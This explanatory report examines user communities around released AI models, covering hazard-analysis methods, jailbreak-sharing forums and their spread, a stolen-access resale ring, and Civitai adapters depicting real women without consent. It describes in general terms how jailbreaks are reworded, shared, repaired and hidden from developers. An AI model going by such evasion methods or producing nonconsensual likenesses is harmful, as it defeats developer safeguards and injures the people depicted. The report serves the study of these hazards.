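# User communities that form around released AI models and the risks they create

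## How developers list hazards before release, and what the list depends on

User communities around AI models are groups of people who use, alter or discuss a model together after its release. Some trade jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give answers that its developer trained it to refuse. Others build and share altered versions, take a chatbot as a partner, spread a character that a chatbot plays, or campaign to keep an old model in service. Much of this is harmless, and some of it is useful, much as volunteers help by finding security flaws in open-source software, but some groups have done harm that no member could have done alone.

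Before releasing a model, developers try to list its hazards, which are conditions or courses of events that can lead to harm. A systematic attempt to do this is called a hazard analysis. The list depends on how the analysts describe the system, including who is in it and what they do to one another. A group that forms only after release is hard to describe beforehand.

### Release and access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a panel of experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Releasing a model means giving outsiders access to it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

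For user groups, the most important distinction is whether a model is offered as a service or as a download. In a service, the model stays on the company's computers, and people use it through a web page or have their programs send it requests through an application programming interface (API). The company can log requests, limit their number and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers set by training, and run a private copy. The company then has no log to read, and the user can switch off the filters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that the developer also cannot recall the weights later. Models released in ways that fall between the two tend to leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked within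 12 days.

Open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models in 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed models.

A downloadable model is of little use to someone who lacks the hardware or skill to run it. *Beyond Release* (2025) therefore treats access as separate from release and says it depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. User groups change all three. For example, a volunteer who repackages a large model to run on a home computer widens access to it without any new decision by the developer.

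Users change a model's behavior in a few standard ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. An adapter is a small add-on file with a similar effect. In LoRA, a common type, the user leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter needs 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Files this small are easy to swap. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models without full retraining, in the simplest case by averaging them. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past a model's restrictions by, for example, rewording a forbidden request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. This requires only a text box and leaves the model unchanged.

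### How analysts make the list

Hazard analysis comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Methods differ, but most begin with a description of the system and its surroundings. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one widely taught method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and advise analysts to draw its boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. For a nuclear power plant, the escape of radioactive material is a hazard. The wind and the nearby city lie outside the boundary, though they affect how many people die.

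The analysts then name the entities inside the boundary and how they act on one another. Leveson and Thomas draw this as feedback loops that show who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. For every interaction, the analysts ask how it could lead to a loss and why that might happen.

An accident can happen without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental-car company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The devices worked as designed, but they disabled all the company's cars on the region's ferries, where cars move with their engines off. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. If the designers had considered only the car, the driver and the thief, they could have studied all three in detail and still missed this hazard, because it also involved the ferry.

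Developers then assess each hazard's severity and the controls for it. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, describe how OpenAI did this for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. They graded severity from 1 (catastrophic, for instance a death) to 4 (minor, with no lasting harm), and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Each hazard got a pair of grades, such as 2B, and each pair had a rule for how to handle the risk. In one example from their sample table, a coder enters a faulty line and Codex completes it with further faults. They rated this hazard 2B, which their scale treats as unacceptable and requires developers to stop and rectify. With security-checking tools, targeted training and documentation in place, they rated it 2C, a risk that senior managers may accept or reject.

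Khlaaf and colleagues considered a wide range of hazards, including bias, lost jobs, export law and radicalisation. They stated their assumption that people would reach the model through an API or through GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Several of their controls, such as rate limits and blocking completions, work only while the company controls access to the model. If OpenAI had published the weights, the same hazards would have needed other controls. The people in the three sample rows are coders, people affected by their software, and states or political groups that might build weapons. None of the rows concerns interactions between users.

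### A chatbot with one user, then with a forum

In this example, a company runs a chatbot as a service. The description has four entities: the model, a filter, one adult user and the company. An analyst might start with the rows below, which use the Codex scale and invented ratings.

| Interaction | What can go wrong | Rating | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a safe dose of a medicine | The chatbot gives a wrong dose and the user takes it | 1D | Tests on medical questions; advice to ask a pharmacist |
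| The user rewords a request that the chatbot refused | The chatbot gives instructions for a crime | 3C | Training against known tricks; output filter; closing the account |
| The user confides in the chatbot every night | The chatbot agrees with a plan for self-harm | 1D | Crisis-line message; staff review of flagged conversations |
| The company replaces the model | The user's saved instructions stop working | 4B | Notice before the change |

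Now add a fifth entity, a public forum run by somebody else, where some thousands of the chatbot's users post.

| Interaction | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A member posts a wording that got past a refusal | People who could not have found it copy it |
| The company blocks the wording, and members compare what still works | The group repairs the jailbreak faster than any one person could |
| Members read one another's conversations with the chatbot | They strengthen each other's belief in something false that the chatbot wrote |
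| Members hear that the company will replace the model | They press the company together, and it keeps a model that it had safety reasons to withdraw |

The analyst could just about fit the copied wording into the earlier table by raising the rating of the rewording row from 3C to 3A, since a person who pastes a jailbreak from a forum looks the same to the company as one who thought of it. The other three lines don't fit, because each depends on dealings between users, and the description includes only one user. The old controls are also poorly suited to these hazards. Closing the account of the user who found the jailbreak doesn't remove the wording from the forum, which the company doesn't control.

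These lines are examples of community hazards, which arise because users share, divide work or act together, even if none of them intends harm. A rough test is to imagine the same number of users with no way to communicate. If a million people separately get bad medical advice, the harm is large, but it would happen even if they couldn't communicate, so it is an ordinary hazard multiplied by a million. The repaired jailbreak is a community hazard because it depends on users communicating. In many real cases, one person could suffer the harm alone, but a group makes it more likely or worse. The community hazard is then the added likelihood or severity.

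### Three kinds of uncertainty

Adding the forum took one sentence because everybody knows what a forum is. It would have been harder if forums did not exist. In *Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, the economists Lane and Maxfield (2005) distinguished three kinds of uncertainty facing people who bring new technologies to market, and complained that most economists had dealt with only one.

Lane and Maxfield define truth uncertainty as uncertainty about whether a proposition is true or false. For example, a company may not know whether fewer than one in a thousand of its chatbot's medical answers contain a dangerous dose, but it knows what test would settle the question and can run it.

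Semantic uncertainty is uncertainty about what a proposition means. Suppose the company wants to be sure that "the chatbot does not make users dependent". Two reviewers read the same logs of a man who talks to the chatbot for two hours a night and sleeps better as a result. They disagree about whether he is dependent or has a habit that does him good. More logs will not resolve the disagreement until they agree on what "dependent" means.

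Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about what kinds of entities exist, or will come to exist, in the world in which one acts. Lane's *Complexity and Innovation Dynamics* gives an example from printing. Gutenberg's workshop had found a quicker and cheaper way to copy a manuscript. Almost at once, Fust and Schoeffer, who headed the first printing enterprise, had to pay for the paper for over a hundred copies before they had sold any. They had to work out how to finance, choose and sell books, and to find customers who could never have afforded a hand-copied one. New kinds of text followed. A cautious person in the workshop could have listed smudged ink and broken type as hazards, but could hardly have listed the ruin of a publisher with a thousand unsold copies, because the trade of publishing printed books did not yet exist.

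Lane argues that people facing truth uncertainty can list every possible consequence and are unsure only which will occur. Under ontological uncertainty, they cannot state the possible consequences at all, because the agents who will carry the effects of their actions, and the standards those agents will use to judge them, are still taking shape.

In a hazard table, doubt about truth affects the probability rating and can be reduced by testing. Doubt about meaning, or semantic uncertainty, affects how people read a row, perhaps how severe they think the hazard is, and can be reduced by discussion. Ontological uncertainty can keep a hazard out of the table altogether, because an analyst needs a name, or at least a description, to list it. Semantic and ontological uncertainty overlap slightly. A passage from Lane and Maxfield's working paper, quoted in Microsoft's blog post *Ontological Uncertainty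 and Innovation*, describes how people who explore a difference over meaning may end up creating new kinds of artifacts or agents.

Safety engineers use the term "ontological uncertainty" more loosely. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), a paper on automated driving, defines it as complete ignorance of a relevant aspect of the system being modeled. Its example is a universe of point masses in which the model leaves out a third mass. That mass already exists, and somebody else might know about it. Nobody could have known about the publishing trade in Gutenberg's workshop, because it did not exist yet. A hazard list can have a gap because the analysts missed something that exists or because the thing does not exist yet, and only the second reason would excuse every analyst. *Dark Speculation* (2025) holds that frontier AI differs in this respect from fields such as drug regulation,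 where people often know what can go wrong and where to look (liver damage, for example). Whether that difference applies to user communities depends on what already existed when developers listed the hazards.

### What developers publish

Outsiders usually see a release document, such as a model card or system card, in which the developer states a model's known risks and tests, but they rarely see the full hazard analysis. A model card is often a short page beside the download. A system card tends to be longer and to cover a finished product's filters and other safeguards. Solaiman lists such documentation, along with descriptions of the training data and evaluation results, among the components that a developer may publish or may withhold for reasons such as privacy and intellectual property.

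Many large developers decide in advance which dangers they will test for most thoroughly, and list them in a safety framework that applies to all their models. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's covers a similar set. Cohere's is unusual in naming child sexual exploitation. The report finds that the frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less weight to some prominent ones, including intimate images made without consent. Law has also begun to shape these documents. The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice gives guidance on model documentation, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks.

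Listing hazards is harder when a model's weights are open, because the model that causes harm may not be the one the developer tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to examine what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. A hazard's absence from a release document is also weak evidence that the developer overlooked it, since the developer may have discussed it and left it out, or judged it too minor to include. The document does show what the developer was willing to tell the public when it was published.

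### Four questions for each case

Leveson and Thomas use a separate method, called CAST, to work backwards from an accident to its causes. The seven cases below also work backwards, from a group and the associated harm to the model's release. This risks hindsight bias, because once a group is famous, it seems obvious that somebody should have expected it. Each case is therefore examined with the same four questions, which keep track of when things happened.

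1. What existed at release? If people had already gathered around an earlier model in the same way, the developer had an entity to name. If they had not, the gap may be a case of ontological uncertainty.
2. What did the release document say? The version that counts is the one the developer published with the model. Later editions may contain what the developer learned from the harm.
3. What did the group add? The comparison is with the same number of people using the same model, each alone.
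4. Who noticed the harm, and when? It may have been the developer, a journalist, an outside researcher or the members themselves. A company that runs a service has logs to look at, while the developer of a downloaded model usually has to wait for someone to tell it.

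## Forums that share jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon began posting ways around its restrictions on Twitter and Reddit. A few regulars gathered other people's finds into blog posts and online collections. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of the most active participants in December 2022 and January 2023. They point out that tampering with a device had usually taken specialist skill, as when early iPhone owners unlocked their phones to install pirated software. Chatbots accept and reply in ordinary sentences, so anyone who could write could try to get around a chatbot's restrictions and see at once whether the attempt had worked.

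The group was small at first and had no single meeting place. One interviewee thought that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active. In their group chats, someone would post an odd result and the others would rework it, which the interviewee compared to improvised theatre. Other people met on Slack or on Discord, a chat service divided into "servers" that people join through invitation links. Dedicated forums followed within weeks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found people posting prompts, the texts that users type to a chatbot, on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak from February 2023. The forum gained 12,800 members in six months.

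### The first year of shared prompts

Shen and colleagues collected prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers and three prompt-sharing websites, and in two public datasets. They relied mainly on the tags users put on their posts to tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost completely.

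The collection contained 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks, 425 came from Reddit, 469 from Discord and 509 from the websites. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and posting them for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. Those 28 made up 3.5% of the accounts and, on that average, posted about 18% of the jailbreaks. The most active was a Discord account that shared 36 jailbreaks across three servers in 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

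The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. Shen and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn each prompt into every other prompt, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used a standard algorithm to group the linked prompts. About nine in ten clusters were small. A typical small cluster came from two accounts, appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The large clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven places and 208 days. According to Shen and colleagues, this is probably because people share and vary the prompts that work and drop the rest.

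Until August 2023, most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, prompt-sharing websites supplied more than 75% of them. Before the shift, a new family of jailbreaks usually reached these websites last, on average 23 days after it first appeared on a forum. Afterwards, several new families appeared on the websites first. Some users of the websites packaged a prompt together with a model, so that visitors could use the result without copying the prompt. The forums became places to advertise these packages.

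One family of jailbreak prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found comments in which members asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. These members could use one another's work while hiding it from OpenAI.

All these figures count accounts that shared prompts, though one person may have held several accounts. Shen and colleagues could not see how many people copied a prompt, since copying leaves no trace on the forum, and they could not tell whether a reader wanted a rude limerick or help with fraud. The study therefore does not estimate how much harm the prompts caused. It found Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT", so it missed groups that were unlisted or used another name.

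### What a group can do that a lone user cannot

An example with invented numbers shows how much sharing helps. Suppose that anyone who spends an evening trying has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a working jailbreak. If 1,000 people try separately, on average one of them finds a jailbreak each evening and the rest go without. If they share what they find, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that all 1,000 will have one by the end of the first evening. When the company blocks it, a person working alone would need 1,000 evenings on average to find another, while the group would need fewer than two.

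Real members copy one another's ideas, so they don't search independently as the calculation assumes. Most members probably don't search at all. If only 28 people were searching, the expected wait would rise to about 36 evenings, which is still far shorter than 1,000.

Sharing also helps preserve what people learn about jailbreaks. Jailbreaks go out of date because developers keep changing their models, and most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had only loose notes, half-sorted documents and screenshots. Several said they ought to be more organised. Anyone who collected and annotated the scattered examples therefore helped everyone else. The prompt websites later did this better, with titles, tags and, on one site, votes on how well each prompt worked, so a newcomer could start from the best of several months' attempts.

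Members also divide the work. Some write prompts, and others try them and report back. Under the posts that Shen and colleagues read, people often discussed whether a prompt still worked. Better evidence on teaching comes from a neighbouring group, people on 4chan and Reddit who use AI, mostly image models, to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied this group in *It Takes a Forum*. In more than 280,000 comments posted to 4chan between June and November 2025, they distinguished people who make pictures from those who request them, chat or teach. The teachers wrote guides and answered questions from beginners who got stuck. The researchers linked teachers to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer started making pictures. Some of those newcomers would have learned anyway, and because 4chan users are anonymous by default, researchers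 can follow only a minority of them over time. A company that looks only at one user's requests will not see who taught that user.

The evidence that users repair jailbreaks after a model is updated is more mixed. Shared jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT, which suggests that members were reworking their prompts in response. Most of the prompts in the collection stopped working after the November update, but Shen and colleagues restored much of the effectiveness of the strongest ones with light edits. This was a laboratory test, and it did not measure how fast a forum would have made the same edits. The oldest large family of prompts, which first appeared on 8 January 2023, stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI had fixed too many of the weaknesses it relied on.

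Forums may add less skill to jailbreaking than their activity suggests. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Chatbots' replies had also become less toxic over time. The researchers concluded that users had reached a ceiling in complexity and that defences were improving faster than attacks. Shen and colleagues' finding that shared jailbreaks were one and a half times as long as other prompts, and growing longer, seems to conflict with this, though a long text need not be complex. If the ceiling is real, forums mainly spread and preserve fairly simple jailbreaks. Simple jailbreaks have been enough to break models. The best shared prompts worked nearly every time on the models of 2023, and *State of Jailbreaks*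 (Davies, 2025) reported that every leading model could still be broken, though some now took hours instead of minutes.

### Why people take part

Most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees jailbroke models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. They set each other games, such as getting the model to recommend something absurd or criminal, and enjoyed the failures as well as the successes. The interviewees included security testers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

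Others were worried, including one who wanted to show that OpenAI's leaders did not have their model under control and thought the public should see how quickly a clever opponent could get past the safeguards. Some hoped an employer would notice them. Many mentioned the recognition a popular post brings, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a comic rewriting of a song.

The sample leans towards people with nothing to hide, because Inie and colleagues first approached those who posted most openly and then asked them to suggest others. They also defined the activity as non-malicious, and acknowledged that people were unlikely to confess crimes to them. Their interviews show that many jailbreakers mean no harm, but cannot be used to estimate the share who do.

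*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey of ordinary users in which 168 men and 60 women, about a third of the men and a sixth of the women, said they had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. They gave three reasons in fairly similar numbers: entertainment, testing the limits, and getting information the chatbot had refused to give. Among the men, for example, 85 wanted information, and 98 or 99 gave each of the other reasons. Jailbreaking at this rate is too common to be explained by a few forums, and many of these people may have acted alone. Forums therefore add only part of the total harm from jailbreaks.

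Good intentions do not reduce that added hazard much. A person who posts a working prompt to win approval also gives it to readers who may want to misuse it, and cannot control who uses it. Only one interviewee recalled being criticized for publishing jailbreaks, and that happened once.

### Larger groups and a ban

In May 2023 a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator opened a Discord server where others could share their methods, according to VentureBeat. By late 2025 smaller organised teams had also formed. The description of *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, mentions a Discord server with 40,000 members and a collective of 28 people who present themselves as ethical hackers.

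The Reddit forum had more than 229,000 users when Reddit closed it in December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology site, reported that members had no warning and that Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with normal use of the site. Many members went to Discord, and some moved their prompts to services that no single company runs. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset on the effects of moderation, includes several well-known forums that Reddit had shut down earlier and whose members rebuilt them on a rival site, Voat, often using their old usernames.

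Newer research describes a network spread across several platforms. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks as they appeared online, found that 42.9% surfaced first on Discord. This is consistent with the earlier move to websites, since a prompt can begin in a chat and end up in a collection where far more people find it. In the IT Brew article *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks online threats, said that people now discover methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and use X for promotion. Aliapoulios called the part about X a subjective interpretation. The account also covers criminals who sell stolen data, so it describes a wider group than the hobbyists of 2022.

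### What OpenAI could have named

Forums for sharing ChatGPT jailbreaks formed only after people began using it, but similar communities already existed. Phone owners had shared ways around manufacturers' restrictions for years, and many people defeated copy protection on games as a hobby. An analyst in November 2022 could therefore have predicted that ChatGPT users would exchange methods. It would have been harder to foresee how many people would join in once they needed only plain language to do it.

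Organised jailbreaking was already visible when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Reddit forum was open, the first large family of prompts had been spreading for two months, and Inie and colleagues report that model developers were using the best-known public collections. Ontological uncertainty therefore cannot explain a failure to list organised jailbreaking as a hazard of GPT-4.

The parts of OpenAI's usage policy that Shen and colleagues tested dealt mainly with individual users. They took 13 forbidden scenarios from the policy, including fraud, malware, hate speech and legal advice, had GPT-4 generate 30 questions for each, and checked the questions by hand. All 13 scenarios concern things one person might ask a chatbot for, rather than passing a working prompt to thousands of others.

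Such a policy lists what users may not do, and is a poor guide to what a company expects them to do. OpenAI also took some countermeasures without describing them. Shen and colleagues inferred that it had added one in November 2023, because so many jailbreak prompts stopped working at once. Its staff may well have been watching the forums as communities, although its public rules addressed individual users.

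### The trade in stolen access

People need access to a model to use a jailbreak, and a company that catches someone using a jailbreak can close their account. People who wanted a chatbot to act out scenes its developer forbade therefore had a reason to look for access that could not be traced to them. Jailbreaks already resembled role-play prompts. When Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts they studied by meaning, most jailbreaks lay near ordinary requests for games and invented characters, although that may reflect how people phrased them more than what they wanted.

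*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, members used login details that customers had accidentally exposed to get into those customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for producing forbidden material. Microsoft divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users, who made the forbidden material.

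The users often made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, also mentions misogynistic images. Microsoft does not say how many buyers came from role-play forums, and the harms it describes involve images more than conversations. An email to its lawyers claimed that one seller's service had more than 3,500 users, but the number may be unreliable because several emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

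Each role depended on the others, since most buyers would have had neither the tools nor the stolen logins, and the people who built the tools needed buyers to earn anything. Companies usually respond to abuse in their logs by closing the account, but here that cuts off the paying customer whose login the group stole, while the buyer can move to another stolen account.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court allowed the company to seize a website the group relied on. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, its members began guessing one another's identities, and some posted the names, photographs and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to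 avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft said it was preparing referrals to the police in several countries.

Microsoft cited quarrels among members as evidence that the seizure was a strong deterrent. The quarrels suggest that the group lost trust as well as a website, but they do not show that buyers stopped buying. The claims against the four were also still allegations in a civil suit. Schneier on Security welcomed the case in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (2025) but doubted that it would matter in the end.

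### Public jailbreaking as unpaid testing

Many jailbreakers argue that they do developers a favour. Companies pay "red teams" to attack their systems and report the faults, and people on forums do similar work unpaid, in public and in far greater numbers. The early history supports them. Inie and colleagues found that developers were short of such testers in 2022 and learned from the public collections, and that even professional red teamers had used Twitter to develop their methods. Academics also use this material. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who research red teaming, one participant's team gathered forum discussions to learn how people attack chatbots by hand.

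Some forum members publish jailbreaks partly because developers do not always respond to reports of them. Shen and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI and three other model developers, but only one of the four, LMSYS, had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper.

A bounty programme is meant to keep the benefit and reduce the danger. The company pays outsiders who report faults privately, so that it can fix them before anyone else learns of them. This works only if good testers take part and the company acts quickly. *Jailbreaking AGI* says that Pliny turned down a challenge from Anthropic, and that John V's collective avoids projects whose data it cannot publish. *PrompTrend* notes that Discord's bounty page allows staff several days to assess a report, and a public prompt can spread widely in that time.

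Contests have a different weakness. In HackAPrompt, a worldwide competition, players nearly always had to make the model print a specific phrase. Organisers can score that easily, and they collected many attacks. But Inie and colleagues wondered whether a fixed target changes what people try, and someone who only wants to win may never look for the most damaging fault.

Whether posting jailbreaks openly does more good than harm depends partly on how the developer released the model. The company behind a hosted chatbot can read the post and change the model, so the fault may do harm for only a few days. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model keep the faulty version, and those who use uncensored models, which third parties have altered so that they no longer refuse requests, don't need a jailbreak. The case for jailbreak forums as unpaid testing is therefore strongest for hosted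 services like ChatGPT, if their developers monitor the forums.

Bans make jailbreakers harder for developers to monitor. Since January 2026, X's terms have forbidden attempts to override safety controls by jailbreaking, and users who break the rule can lose their accounts. Developers could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak as easily as any member could, but many of its members have since moved to Discord, where developers need an invitation link to join a server. Some earlier jailbreakers on Discord had asked one another to keep their prompts out of public view.

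## Makers of personalised image models on Civitai

People who download a model can modify it and share their changes, as well as get round its restrictions. Users of the website Civitai began doing this with image models in November 2022, and by January 2025 they had posted more than 220,000 adapters that teach a model a new subject or style. Many of these are for generating cartoon characters, clothes or scenery, but about 15% are for generating images of a particular real person, nearly always a woman, with no sign that the person agreed.

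### The misuses named in 2022

Most of the early adapters worked with Stable Diffusion, which the research group CompVis released in August 2022 with the companies Runway and Stability AI. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by the developers Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, listed "Impersonating individuals without their consent" as one of eight examples of misuse before anyone had built a website around the practice.

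Rombach and Esser's line about sex, "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it", oddly protects someone who stumbles on a picture but not the person shown in it. They had copied the list from the card for an earlier image model, DALL-E Mini, and wrote that it applied "in the same way" to theirs. They also warned in their own card that the training pictures included adult material, which made the model unfit for products without further safety measures. They wrote that the model might draw faces badly, so a reader in 2022 could have concluded that convincing impersonation was some way off.

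The model card doesn't mention adapters or a place to trade them. Its examples describe things one person might do with a picture. A hazard table would have listed impersonation with a single user, leaving out the person who asks for a likeness, the person who makes it, the site that ranks it and the hundreds of people who download it.

Much of this already existed when Stable Diffusion was released in August 2022. Researchers had published LoRA for language models in 2021, and a paper on textual inversion, another way to teach an image model a new subject from a few pictures, appeared in the same month as the release. People who made sexual fakes of women were also a known group. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) cites a 2019 report by the company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of online deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures or videos of identifiable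 people) were pornographic. An analyst at the time could therefore have predicted that this group would use Stable Diffusion, but would have found it harder to predict a public exchange where each small file held one woman's likeness, because no such exchange existed. Ontological uncertainty excuses part of the gap, but not the failure to mention the people in the pictures.

### Open weights, adapters and a website

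Wagner and Cetinic trace the community to 2021, when OpenAI showed its image generator DALL-E but published only one component, CLIP, which matches pictures with text. Hobbyists built their own generators around CLIP and shared them on Discord and social media, mostly to make art. Stable Diffusion gave them a complete model they could run at home. Programmers then wrote applications with ordinary menus and buttons, so people who couldn't code could also use adapters.

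Adapters became very easy to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) concluded from makers' descriptions and online tutorials that someone with a powerful home computer could make an adapter that reproduces any person's likeness in 15 minutes, using about 20 photographs.

People share the files on Civitai, which works much like a social network. A maker posts a model with sample pictures and descriptive tags, and other users can download it, like it, comment on it or tip the maker in a virtual currency called Buzz. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) report in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* that Civitai had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month in November 2024. Adapters made up 94% of the models and other files that Wagner and Cetinic found there.

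Without open weights, the company running the model could have refused to load an adapter of a real person. Without adapters, making each likeness would have required retraining a large model. Without a site that strangers could search, most of the files would probably have stayed on their makers' computers or in small chat groups.

### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's API to collect data on every model whose maker had tagged it "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, four in five of them LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened, an average of about 430 downloads per model. A model that took its maker 15 minutes could therefore be used by hundreds of people who had never collected a photograph.

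The tag covered more than film stars. More than 1,000 of the models also had a tag for Instagram, and hundreds had tags for YouTube, Twitch or TikTok. At least one was of an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues give only that one example, so their study doesn't show how often makers targeted little-known people.

The figure of 96% of models targeting women comes from a second, smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face, the largest general site for sharing AI models, for image models with "Stable Diffusion" or "Flux" in their names. (Flux is a newer open-weight model that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.) After excluding models with few downloads, they read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models. They judged that 2,083 of these depicted identifiable people, and that 2,008 of those depicted women.

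The study has other limits. Makers chose the tags, so some models may be missing or wrongly included. Download counts don't show how many people used a model, how many pictures they made or whether the pictures were sexual. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an openly pornographic tag, although Hawkins and colleagues suspect that makers worded their pages to stay within the rules. The researchers made no pictures themselves, for ethical reasons. They saw only public files, and people may keep the worst ones private.

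A few makers posted many of the models. The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these accounts had posted just one, and one account had posted 975.

### What users made and how they labelled it

Wagner and Cetinic collected details of 40.6 million pictures and about 231,000 models posted to Civitai up to the end of 2024. Using the site's "person of interest" flag, they counted 33,804 adapters of real people. This is close to the count by Hawkins and colleagues because the two studies largely describe the same files, so the numbers should not be added together. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, Wagner and Cetinic had 16,078 names. Actors were the largest group in nearly every country, but Japan had an unusually high number of voice actors.

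The share of pictures that Civitai rated above its mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. These figures are less extreme than they sound because the next level up includes revealing clothes and light violence, and the rating software tends to judge women's bodies more strictly than men's. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with what Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, he had said that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above". One user put the pornographic share at 90%.

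Wagner and Cetinic also tested the site's ten most popular complete models with the prompts "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, and many of the men wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models showed the same bias less strongly. Some of the ten were specialised pornographic models, so the results reflect what people on Civitai download more than they reflect image models in general.

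The site's subculture also affected adapters through their training captions. A maker needs a caption for every training picture, and most use a program to write them. The most popular captioning programs learned their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime picture board whose users have many labels for sex but few for nature or art history. Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 of the most downloaded files, and more than 70% had Danbooru-style captions, as did 42.6% of the adapters of real people. About half of the files with readable captions had a label from Danbooru's sexual category, and 5.6% had terms that the board's users apply to sexualised drawings of children.

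One group's habits had therefore shaped files made by people who may never have visited the board. This could happen without anyone intending it, because makers chose the captioning program to save time. Captions show how someone labelled the training pictures, but not what other people later did with the adapter.

Wagner and Cetinic argue that Civitai made abuse seem normal. Their figures fit that view, but they also fit a simpler explanation. Commercial image generators filter out nudity, so people who already wanted it may have moved to Civitai.

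### Paid requests and other rewards

In late 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer Buzz to whoever best fulfils a request. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes one targeting a private person with no significant public presence online. Another targeted Michele Alves, an Instagram influencer, who told the reporter, "I don't know what measures I could take".

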